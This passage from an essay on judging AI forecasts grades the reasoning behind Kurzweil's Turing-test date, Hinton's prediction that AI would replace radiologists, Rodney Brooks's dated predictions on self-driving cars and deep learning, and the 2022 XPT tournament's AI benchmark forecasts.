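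If a machine passes the Turing test by 2029, anyone who said "centuries" was badly wrong. But that wouldn't show that Kurzweil's reasons were right. He expected a $4,000 computer to match the raw capacity of the brain by 2019, and brain scans to provide algorithms for neural networks. Armstrong and colleagues say forecasts like this assume that AI needs only "grind", meaning steady work at a fairly predictable pace. If it also needs "insight", meaning ideas nobody has had yet, the date can't be predicted from a hardware trend. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, which was still open when they wrote and was proved, with AI, only in November 2026.

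Kurzweil's experience building AI products might be a reason to trust his predicted date for AI a little more. Armstrong and colleagues say that experts' dates for AI look no different from anyone else's, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of that number had typically been too high. Researchers did not get the better algorithms by copying them from brain scans.

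A forecaster who looks only at hardware could still predict the right year for human-level AI if they also underestimate how much computing it needs, because the two errors can cancel out. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times more effective computing than is available today, where effective computing means raw speed multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If hardware improves tenfold every five years and algorithms don't improve, it will take 30 years. If algorithms also improve a hundredfold every five years, it will take only 10. A forecaster who ignored algorithms would 
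predict 10 years only if they thought a hundredfold increase was enough.

Kurzweil still has a good argument in his favor. Hardware may have set the pace indirectly, because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The counterfactual resiliency check also helps here. The hardware trend would fix the date to within a few years if researchers were bound to find the right algorithms soon after computers became fast enough. But if progress depended on a few ideas that could easily have come later, a small change in history could have moved the date by a decade. The field took up backpropagation about a decade after Paul Werbos discovered it, which suggests that such delays happen. So if a machine passes by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve a lot of credit for expecting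 human-level AI within decades, but much less for getting the year right.

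## The forecast that AI would replace radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers who had shown in 1986 that backpropagation could train hidden units, spoke about the future of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. The podcast Data Skeptic places the talk at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. It was "just completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The New Republic quotes him as then adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

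Both time limits have passed, and there are more radiologists now than in 2016. The skeptics who said AI wouldn't replace radiologists were right, but they gave very different reasons, some of which turned out to be wrong.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found Hinton's argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans now separates the forecast about software, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about training doctors, which also depended on many things outside that expertise.

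### Hinton's later comments

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called the forecast "a bad prediction". He had not expected faster, cheaper reading to lead to more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he was "way early".

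These accounts don't quite match what he said in 2016. In the 2026 interview, he remembered predicting that radiologists would stop reading scans in about five years, a stronger claim than he made, and he left out the ten-year limit. His 2025 account is weaker than the original. If he meant only image analysis, he had no grounds for telling anyone to stop training radiologists, unless analyzing images is all radiologists do. A grader should therefore use his 2016 wording.

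### What happened to the profession

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years and that there is still a "huge shortage". The Mayo Clinic had around 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 by 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, according to figures collected by the writer Deena Mousa and quoted by Gans. Fortune puts the 2025 average at $571,000. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35 percent over the same decade, so on Mousa's figures pay rose by only about 10 percent in real terms.

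Imaging software has spread too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved hundreds of AI models for imaging, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the Mayo Clinic's radiology department uses more than 250. But very little of the work is fully automated. American products mostly mark suspicious areas, take measurements or move urgent scans up the queue, and a radiologist is still responsible for the report. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a typical recent approval, for software that only points out possible abnormalities.

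Software that drafts whole reports is at an earlier stage. In 2026 the FDA gave two such products "breakthrough" status, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This status speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit sales. In 32 European countries, however, software from the company Vara has been allowed since September 2026 to report normal breast screening exams without a radiologist looking at them, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

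### The steps of the argument

Hinton's advice made sense only if software would soon read images as well as radiologists, if reading images was essentially their whole job, if hospitals would let software do it, and if demand for scans wouldn't grow enough to keep radiologists busy. If each of these had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 percent. To be 95 percent sure of all four, Hinton would have had to be almost 99 percent sure of each.

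Hinton's forecast was most accurate about how well software would read scans. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a neural network with nine radiologists on 14 conditions. The network did about as well as the radiologists on ten, better on one and worse on three. This was only two years after Hinton made his forecast, but spotting a listed condition is much easier than noticing whatever is wrong.

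*Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) tested the five-year forecast using mock versions of one part of the British qualifying exam. Candidates have 35 minutes to read 30 X-rays and must get at least 27 right. The software passed two of ten mock exams, even when the images it couldn't interpret were excluded, while the average recently qualified radiologist passed four. So deep learning did not yet outperform radiologists, though it was closer than most skeptics had expected.

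Later results are stronger. In MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and cut the number of readings by 44 percent. The software selected which exams needed a second radiologist and marked suspicious areas, so the trial tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. *Hinton Was Wrong!* (Sina, 2026), a September article on a Chinese news site, reported a paper in *Science* on a general-purpose imaging model that reads at an expert level. Despite the headline, the model's performance is evidence for this part of Hinton's forecast.

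In a 2023 forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one commenter proposed testing the ten-year limit by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a trained physician. The forecast fails this test but passes an easier one that requires only some tools to match radiologists at interpreting images. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some now do this as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better.

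Hinton's worst mistake was his idea of what radiologists do, because he could have checked it in 2016 by asking a few of them. Diagnosis takes only about a third of their time, according to Mousa's article. They also oversee scans, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and decide how technicians should carry out exams.

Hospitals have been slow to hand even the reading of scans to AI. Gans, drawing on Mousa, notes that a company must get new approval when it retrains a model, and that insurers are wary of covering automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many patients. The savings would also be small. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* puts radiologists' salaries at less than 1 percent of hospital operating costs. But part of the delay came from the software. Most models detect one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens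 of them to cover a day's work.

Suppose that reading takes a third of a radiologist's time and that the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans. If software halved the reading time, each scan would take five-sixths as much of the radiologist's time, and 20 percent more scans would fill the time saved. Even if software did all the reading, 50 percent more scans would keep every radiologist employed.

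Demand did grow, but probably not mainly because AI made scans cheaper, since AI still does so little of the work alone. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) points to an aging population in the San Francisco Bay Area and estimates that the area is short about 600 of the technologists who take the scans. This shortage is evidence of demand for imaging, but it doesn't show how well software reads the results.

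The forecast may have made radiologists scarcer. Harvey (2018), in *Why AI will not replace radiologists*, complained that the forecast was putting junior doctors off the specialty. The young doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. If many did, Hinton helped cause the shortage that people now cite against him. The effect was probably small in the United States, where the number of training places kept growing.

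### Skeptics with the same conclusion

Hinton's advice depended on every step of his argument, so a skeptic who doubted any one step had reason to reject it. That skeptic could doubt a step that held and still be right about the advice because a different step failed.

Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, doubted that software would read scans well. In *Will AI soon put radiologists out of a job?*, Ridley reports a 2016 lecture in which Siegel saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the networks behind recent progress in image recognition could replace radiologists' findings. For 15 years he had offered to wash the car of anyone whose program could find the adrenal glands as well as a fifth grader could after ten minutes of his teaching. He asked how a computer that couldn't even do that would replace him.

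A team at the US National Institutes of Health soon tried to meet Siegel's challenge. Ridley's *How will AI affect radiology over the next 20 years?* describes a 2017 debate in which Siegel's opponent, Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic, said the team's program had scored around 65 to 80 percent on a measure of overlap with the correct outline. Siegel put the overlap at 65 to 68 percent and said a fifth grader with 15 minutes of training would beat it. He may have been right, but he was judging his own challenge, and nobody had set a passing score beforehand. *Exploring Intelligent Healthcare*, Canon Medical's report on a later talk by Siegel, includes an image from an algorithm that finds the adrenal glands and measures their fat content.

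Siegel also argued that replacing radiologists would take thousands of narrow programs, each with its own database, and that this would "absolutely not" happen within 20 years. Blake reports that one approved product now checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions, which weakens this argument, and general-purpose models weaken it further. In *Its Elementary Watson*, the slides for one of his debates with Erickson, Siegel wrote that there was "Zero Chance!" that computers would replace radiologists within 20 years for primary reads, the first interpretation of a scan. Ten years later, European regulators let software do this for normal breast exams. These exams are far from all primary reads, but the decision makes Siegel's estimate of zero look much too confident.

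Siegel also had better reasons. In RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016), an account of another debate, he asked whom a patient would sue after a computer's mistake, and pointed out that radiologists also counsel, teach and console. He predicted there would be more radiologists in 20 years. His forecast didn't change when a program came close to meeting the adrenal challenge, which suggests it never depended on that challenge.

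Erickson was far more optimistic about software. In 2016 he expected it to write reports for mammograms and chest X-rays within five years, and for most diagnostic imaging within 15 to 20. In 2017 he cut the five-year estimate to three. His early dates were wrong, at least for products that American hospitals could buy. But he also thought radiologists would keep their jobs, as accountants did after spreadsheets arrived. His reasoning has held up better than Siegel's doubts about software reading images, because he didn't assume that better software would mean fewer radiologists.

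Other skeptics also put less weight on the limits of software. The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work*, from June 2018, argued that most jobs combine many tasks, and that cheaper scans would create new uses for imaging. Harvey made both arguments. As a trainee, he had seen a hospital add a few evening ultrasound slots to shorten its waiting list, but doctors filled them and asked for more. He also doubted that an AI system would ever claim to make medical decisions itself, except minor ones unlikely to be life-critical. Vara's certification is evidence against that, because telling a woman that her breast exam is normal is not a minor decision.

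The academics Keith Dreyer and Thomas Davenport gave a more careful version in March 2018, which Ridley summarizes in *4 reasons why AI won't replace radiologists*. They thought rules on liability and insurance would have to change before AI could replace radiologists, and that software might need to be much better than radiologists to bring about those changes. Their view allows for a long delay without claiming it will be permanent.

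*Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019) made the strongest argument about the limits of software. Langlotz accepted that a program might match specialists on common chest conditions, but pointed out that one catalog of radiology terms has nearly 20,000 entries, many for rare disorders.

| Reason for doubting replacement | Who gave it | Evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
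| Networks can't match experts at reading | Siegel | Refuted for many single findings |
| Rare diseases still need a radiologist | Langlotz | Mostly holds, but general-purpose models weaken it |
| The job includes many other tasks | Siegel, Harvey, The Economist, Dreyer and Davenport | Borne out |
| Liability and regulation slow adoption | Siegel, Harvey, Dreyer and Davenport | Borne out as a delay, refuted as a permanent barrier |
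| Cheaper scans raise demand | Harvey, The Economist | Demand rose, but probably for other reasons |

These skeptics were all equally accurate, but their reasons deserve different amounts of credit because they support different forecasts about other jobs. Someone who thought networks couldn't read scans would have expected them to fail at similar tasks elsewhere. A skeptic who relied on regulation would expect much less protection for call center workers, whose mistakes rarely kill anyone. Hinton expects AI to replace all call center workers, because demand for their help won't grow much as it gets cheaper. The survival of radiologists is reassuring only about jobs that share whatever protected them, though Gans takes it as reassuring about jobs in general.

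### Early or wrong?

The best defense of Hinton is that he was early rather than wrong. Software has improved greatly at reading scans, and regulators have begun to let it work alone. Siegel thought it silly to expect AI to replace radiologists "in our lifetimes". If AI reads nearly all scans by 2036, Hinton's error of ten or fifteen years will look small compared with Siegel's.

Langlotz's own comparison gives this reply some support, because it shows that a job can survive one wave of automation and still shrink in the next. He pointed out that the number of American bank tellers rose from 485,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. He also cited a projection of 638,000 tellers by 2018, but there were fewer than 500,000 by then, as customers moved to online banking.

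The forecast about software would hold only if AI could read nearly all kinds of scans, including those with rare diseases, better than radiologists do. The advice would also require regulators to let AI work without a radiologist checking, someone to accept liability for its mistakes, and hospitals to need fewer radiologists even as the number of scans grew. The American College of Radiology instead expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 percent over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

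Even then, 2016 would have been the wrong time to stop training. The United States has about 1,000 radiology training places a year, so a ten-year halt would have left it with roughly 10,000 fewer radiologists during a shortage. Hinton no longer defends the advice. When he was asked in 2026 whether there would be fewer radiologists in future, he said he didn't know.

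## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks made his forecasts much more carefully than Hinton, whose forecast about radiologists was a spoken remark with a loose time limit. On January 1, 2018, Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory and founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published 43 predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after he turns 95, and he hasn't missed a year yet.

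Brooks used three labels. "No earlier than 2028" means something won't happen before 2028, "by 2028" means it will happen by the end of that year, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. A few predictions have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date. For example, he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031.

### Why Brooks expected delays

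Brooks argued in 2018 that people underestimate how long it takes to get from a working demonstration to wide use. In 1987 a Munich team's van drove itself 20 kilometers along a public freeway at 90 kilometers an hour. Thirty years later, researchers had improved the driving but had done little work on how such cars would pick up and drop off passengers.

Brooks chose dates by asking how far a technology had already come. If nobody had shown it in a laboratory, it was a very long way off. If only prototypes existed, it was still a long way off. If people already used versions of it on a large scale, it might arrive fairly soon, if there was demand for it. By this rule, electric cars were easy because factories already knew how to make most of the parts, while the hyperloop, a proposed system for sending passengers through tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, was hard.

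To his credit, Brooks also published a case where his method would have failed. By 1996 engineers had defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, because the old one was running out of addresses. By his rules, he would have predicted that everyone would be using it by about 2010. At the end of 2017, IPv6 carried between 2 and 20 percent of most kinds of traffic.

Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) adds rough figures to the argument. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build within a year. Wide use takes another twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. He thinks forecasters go wrong when they see one of these processes moving fast and expect the others to move as fast. A grader should give him credit mainly for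 the 2018 version, which described the gap between demonstration and use but didn't include these figures.

When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten the periods, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. That is a reasonable outside view for cars and robots, because somebody has to build them. But people adopted chatbots much faster than his twenty years, partly because they already owned the phones and computers they needed.

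### The record so far

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though they had been a little too optimistic overall. He updated the record in summer 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not be running in ten major American cities before 2025, or in 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. Waymo was in three cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end, and it planned to reach ten by the end of 2026. He also predicted that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. People on Twitter called him a pessimist for this, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent.

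Robots have developed even more slowly. Brooks predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not be demonstrated in a lab before 2026 or sold as a product before 2030. In mid-2026 he still knew of no such demonstration, nor of any robot that could reliably help an elderly person wash or get out of bed.

The carmakers did far worse. In 2017 Brooks copied a list of industry leaders' predictions about self-driving cars from a website. By the time of *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, the dates for 17 of the 23 predictions had passed, and none of those 17 had come true. One was that Audi would have a fully autonomous car by 2017. In January 2026 he showed a list of 20, of which 18 were due, and again none of those had come true. Some companies had backed down earlier. Daimler's chairman said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles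 could be ready by 2025, but the company announced a "reality check" in November 2019, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has missed more dates than most. In April 2019 he promised a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one of them at the end of that year, but there were none. By then Musk was predicting full autonomy in 2021, which didn't happen either. Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. That October Musk said it would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling the fleet.

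Brooks was clearly closer to the truth than these executives. But they had cars and shares to sell, so beating them is a fairly easy test. Beating forecasters who had nothing to gain from predicting an early date would be a harder test.

### The trouble with "no earlier than"

In *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), Brooks explained that he colors a "no earlier than" date green if the year arrives and the event hasn't happened, and red only if the event happens early. Such a prediction therefore can't be shown to be too pessimistic until the event occurs. If driverless taxis haven't reached 50 cities by January 1, 2028, a skeptic who wrote "no earlier than 2060" will have no more red marks than Brooks.

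A "by" date carries the opposite risk, but only one of Brooks's 18 driving predictions has one. In mid-2026 he settled seven dates ahead of time. Six were "no earlier than" dates, and he judged all six correct. The seventh, a prediction that tourist flights to the edge of space would take off more than once a week by 2026, was wrong.

Every delay helps a "no earlier than" prediction, whatever the cause. The US government ended its tax credits for electric cars in September 2025, and tariffs disrupted supply chains, but neither has much to do with how long a new technology normally takes to spread. Brooks thinks such delays should count. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, he refused to let boosters blame Covid for missed dates, because his predictions were "precisely about the unexpected having bigger impact" than others expect. This is a good answer about dates, since anyone who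 names a year has to allow for bad luck, but it doesn't show that his more specific reasons were right.

Brooks predicted that there would be no freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars before 2021 and no garages where cars park themselves before 2023. Both predictions held because nobody was working on either, and in 2022 he asked whether he really deserved credit for them. He went back and marked the lane prediction as too optimistic.

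In 2018 Brooks expected cities to adopt driverless cars by keeping human drivers out of their way, but Waymo sent its cars into ordinary traffic. He had also stressed concerns about regulation, liability and the handling of passengers. In 2021 he wrote that the industry had stalled before reaching those concerns, because of unusual situations on the road and some fairly common ones. He was right to expect unforeseen obstacles but didn't predict which ones would matter most.

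Turning the predictions into probabilities exposes them to error in both directions. "No earlier than" presumably meant that Brooks thought an earlier date unlikely, not impossible. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, for instance, he thought electric cars might plausibly reach 30 percent of sales in 2026, a year before his date. Suppose, then, that each prediction gave the event a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening early. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

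| Event | Did it happen? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 | No | 0.0025 to 0.04 |
| Electric cars at 30 percent of US sales before 2027 | No | 0.0025 to 0.04 |
| A driverless taxi with any pickup and drop-off point in part of a major US city before 2032 | Yes, if Waymo in San Francisco counts | 0.90 to 0.64 |
| The same | No, if Waymo doesn't count and nobody else manages it | 0.0025 to 0.04 |

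Brooks's average Brier score depends far more on whether Waymo's taxi service counts than on the vagueness of "no earlier than". His average is excellent if Waymo doesn't count, between 0.0025 and 0.04, but rises to between 0.24 and 0.30 if it does, about what he would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

The two clear successes are also weaker evidence than they look. Brooks gave an 80 to 95 percent chance that electric cars would not reach 30 percent in time, and they didn't. A booster who gave them a 60 percent chance of reaching it gave that outcome a 40 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio in Brooks's favor is only 2 to 2.4. A baseline forecast of "nothing will change" would have beaten both forecasters.

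### Is a Waymo taxi driverless?

Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. He didn't mark the prediction as too pessimistic, because the cars can call on remote staff when they get stuck. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, he added the label "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but aren't what companies had promised. His main examples are services that quietly rely on human help.

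Brooks has evidence that he didn't invent this objection to save his forecast, though critics accuse him of rewriting the terms. In 2018 he wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations, and predicted that people would claim the milestones had already been met. In January 2019, well before Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public, he specified that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely".

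Remote help also matters in practice. Waymo's cars sometimes ask a person to confirm what to do when a traffic light is dark. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Remote staff also cost money, and much of the point of driverless cars was to save the cost of a driver. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as asking whether "partial self driving and remote human supervision" can cover its costs at scale.

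The critics still have a case. Waymo's remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light, but don't steer them, and Brooks says this is different from a driver taking back the wheel. Whether it counts as "operating it remotely" is debatable, so his test seems to have widened from remote driving to remote help of any kind. In 2020 he also held it against the Phoenix service that the cars didn't run in the rain, although his prediction about the first driverless taxi had explicitly allowed weather restrictions.

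A test that depends on whether a car gets remote help is also hard to apply. In January 2023 Brooks described his rides with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, as "truly driverless". He took that back a year later, because Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. He was right to change his mind, but if an expert riding in the car can't tell whether it passes the test, the verdict depends on what the company chooses to reveal.

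"Hemming and hawing" is harder to defend than the rule about remote driving. It lets Brooks avoid a red mark when something arrives early but imperfect, while a carmaker that delivers an imperfect version of what it promised is still marked as having missed. A fair scorecard would give both Brooks and the carmaker partial credit.

Brooks has a better objection to counting the San Francisco service, based on the wording of his original prediction. He had specified "arbitrary" pickup and drop-off points, but Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his door. On one ride in August 2026, it left him somewhere else even after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. A grader could reasonably call the prediction a near miss or leave it open for this reason.

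In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his terms for the prediction about 50 cities. He now counts services with remote operators, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong. The concession is welcome, but it doesn't change the result he expects. If he applied the same terms to his other taxi predictions, the one about ten cities would still hold, but the one about San Francisco would depend entirely on the drop-off points. His prediction of no driverless taxi service in a major city before 2022 would depend on whether the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city. A grader should apply one standard to all four predictions.

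The grader should also work from the 2018 post. Brooks says he has never changed the original dates, but the scorecards for 2022, 2023 and 2026 list the first taxi service as "no earlier than 2021" instead of the original 2022. This is probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect his verdict.

### The next big thing in AI

Brooks's predictions about deep learning fared worse. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. He was generous in counting this as correct on the basis of an Economist article about AI's limitations. In the same scorecard, from January 2021, he called the language model GPT-3 an overhyped stupidity and wrote that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3.

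Brooks has admitted he was too pessimistic about venture capitalists when he predicted they would keep overrating deep learning until at least 2021. He said he had written that prediction out of frustration with them, and called it "stupid of me". Forecasters rarely admit that a prediction came from a mood, and a grader should give this one no credit for reasoning, whether or not it came true.

Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He counts large language models, which took off in 2023, as that next big thing. The key paper, on a design called the transformer, had appeared in June 2017. Brooks wrote in 2026 that he "was lucky on that date" and had no idea that the next big thing would be language models.

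A short calculation supports him. Suppose big things in AI arrive at random at a steady rate, and let x be the chance that none arrives in five years. The chance that none arrives in ten years is then x², so the chance that the next one arrives in the second five years, as Brooks predicted, is x − x², which is at most 25 percent. Someone who knew only how often big things arrive could not have been confident of Brooks's five-year window, and he gave no special reason for choosing it.

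Brooks's claim about existing papers rested on better judgment, but it was also safer. He knew from the history of neural networks that breakthroughs usually follow decades of slower work. In 2019 he pointed out that researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year, and that nobody could say which line of work would succeed.

It is also doubtful that language models are "beyond deep learning", since they are a form of it. In 2018 Brooks told a commenter that deep learning's techniques were here to stay, and that he only expected a new "poster child" to take over the hype. Language models meet that standard. But in January 2022 he considered transformers as a candidate and wrote that if derivatives of deep learning were all that emerged, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade", and language models are such a derivative. He wrote both statements before the outcome, but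 the 2018 one is closer to the original prediction and should probably take precedence.

Brooks was also tempted to predict when Bitcoin would fall to $200. It was trading at around $13,000 at the end of 2017, which seemed insane to him. He decided against making the prediction because he had no expertise in the subject and, since the current price made no sense to him, no basis for predicting a future one. That was sound reasoning, but he gets no credit for it on any scorecard.

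## Superforecasters, AI benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

Brooks avoided forecasting Bitcoin because he knew too little about it, but superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, regularly take on questions outside their specialties. Their reputation comes mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics. When dozens of them forecast AI progress in 2022, they were more skeptical than the AI experts and less accurate. Many of the skeptics' reasons were sensible at the time, which raises the question of how much credit forecasters can deserve for good reasoning when their forecasts turn out wrong.

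### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's posts from 2023 list 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Forecasting Research Institute (2025) lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

Participants began by forecasting alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Next, superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued again and submitted new forecasts.

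The organizers rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for good written rationales. For questions that nobody can settle for decades, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of arguing. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the arrival of "advanced AI" shrank by 38 percent, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35 percent. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two people could account for the increase. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from each other, or just because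 they deferred to each other.

### The results by 2025

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

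Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

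The two groups tied overall, but the experts did better on AI and the superforecasters did better on climate technology. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. That made their AI forecasts more accurate, but it might reflect ordinary enthusiasm for their own fields rather than a better understanding of them.

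The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So we can't use the settled questions to decide whose long-range fears to believe. Predicting "no change" does so well on those questions that they could hardly show who is good at foreseeing something unprecedented.

### Sixty-five to one, or four to one

Four of the settled questions were about AI tests. MATH is a set of competition problems for high-school students, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Each group gave these probabilities to what happened:

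| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2 percent | 25 percent | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. A grader who started undecided between the two groups would end up more than 98 percent sure that the experts' probabilities were better.

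But multiplying treats the four outcomes as independent. The superforecasters' figures would then imply about one chance in 32,000 of all four happening, and the experts' figures one in 500. Forecasters could have given those figures without believing that the combination was so unlikely. Suppose instead that a single cause, the pace of AI progress, decided all four outcomes. Any pace fast enough for olympiad gold, the least likely outcome, would then be fast enough for the other three, so the probability of all four would equal the probability of olympiad gold. That was 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts, a ratio of 3.7. With that ratio, the undecided grader should be only 79 percent sure.

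The right figure is probably in between. If the correlation is 0.3, four questions are worth about two independent ones under the formula for correlated questions, and two typical ratios from the table multiply to around 8. A ratio of 8 to 1 is real evidence for the experts, though much weaker than 65 to 1.

The experts' lower Brier score on the olympiad question is evidence only that they were less wrong than the superforecasters. The experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent.

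### Why the skeptics expected less

Each team in the tournament summarized its members' main arguments. The summaries that Hadshar collected cover questions about computing power, "advanced AI" and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can), which look much further ahead than the benchmark questions. Each summary also mixes the views of all the team's members. The summaries are therefore indirect evidence about why the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning olympiad gold.

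Several teams relied on the history of AI forecasts. People had been predicting great things for about 75 years, and most of the predictions had come true late or not at all. One team cited Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This was fair, since Armstrong's volunteers had accepted only about a quarter of them as correct, but those predictions were about how people would live. The record of earlier test-score forecasts is a better comparison for a test score. Another team pointed out that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones faster than expected. Forecasters who took an outside view, basing their forecasts on how similar cases turned out, could therefore reach opposite conclusions. One rationale describes such a split within its team, between people who projected very recent trends and people who took "the long view".

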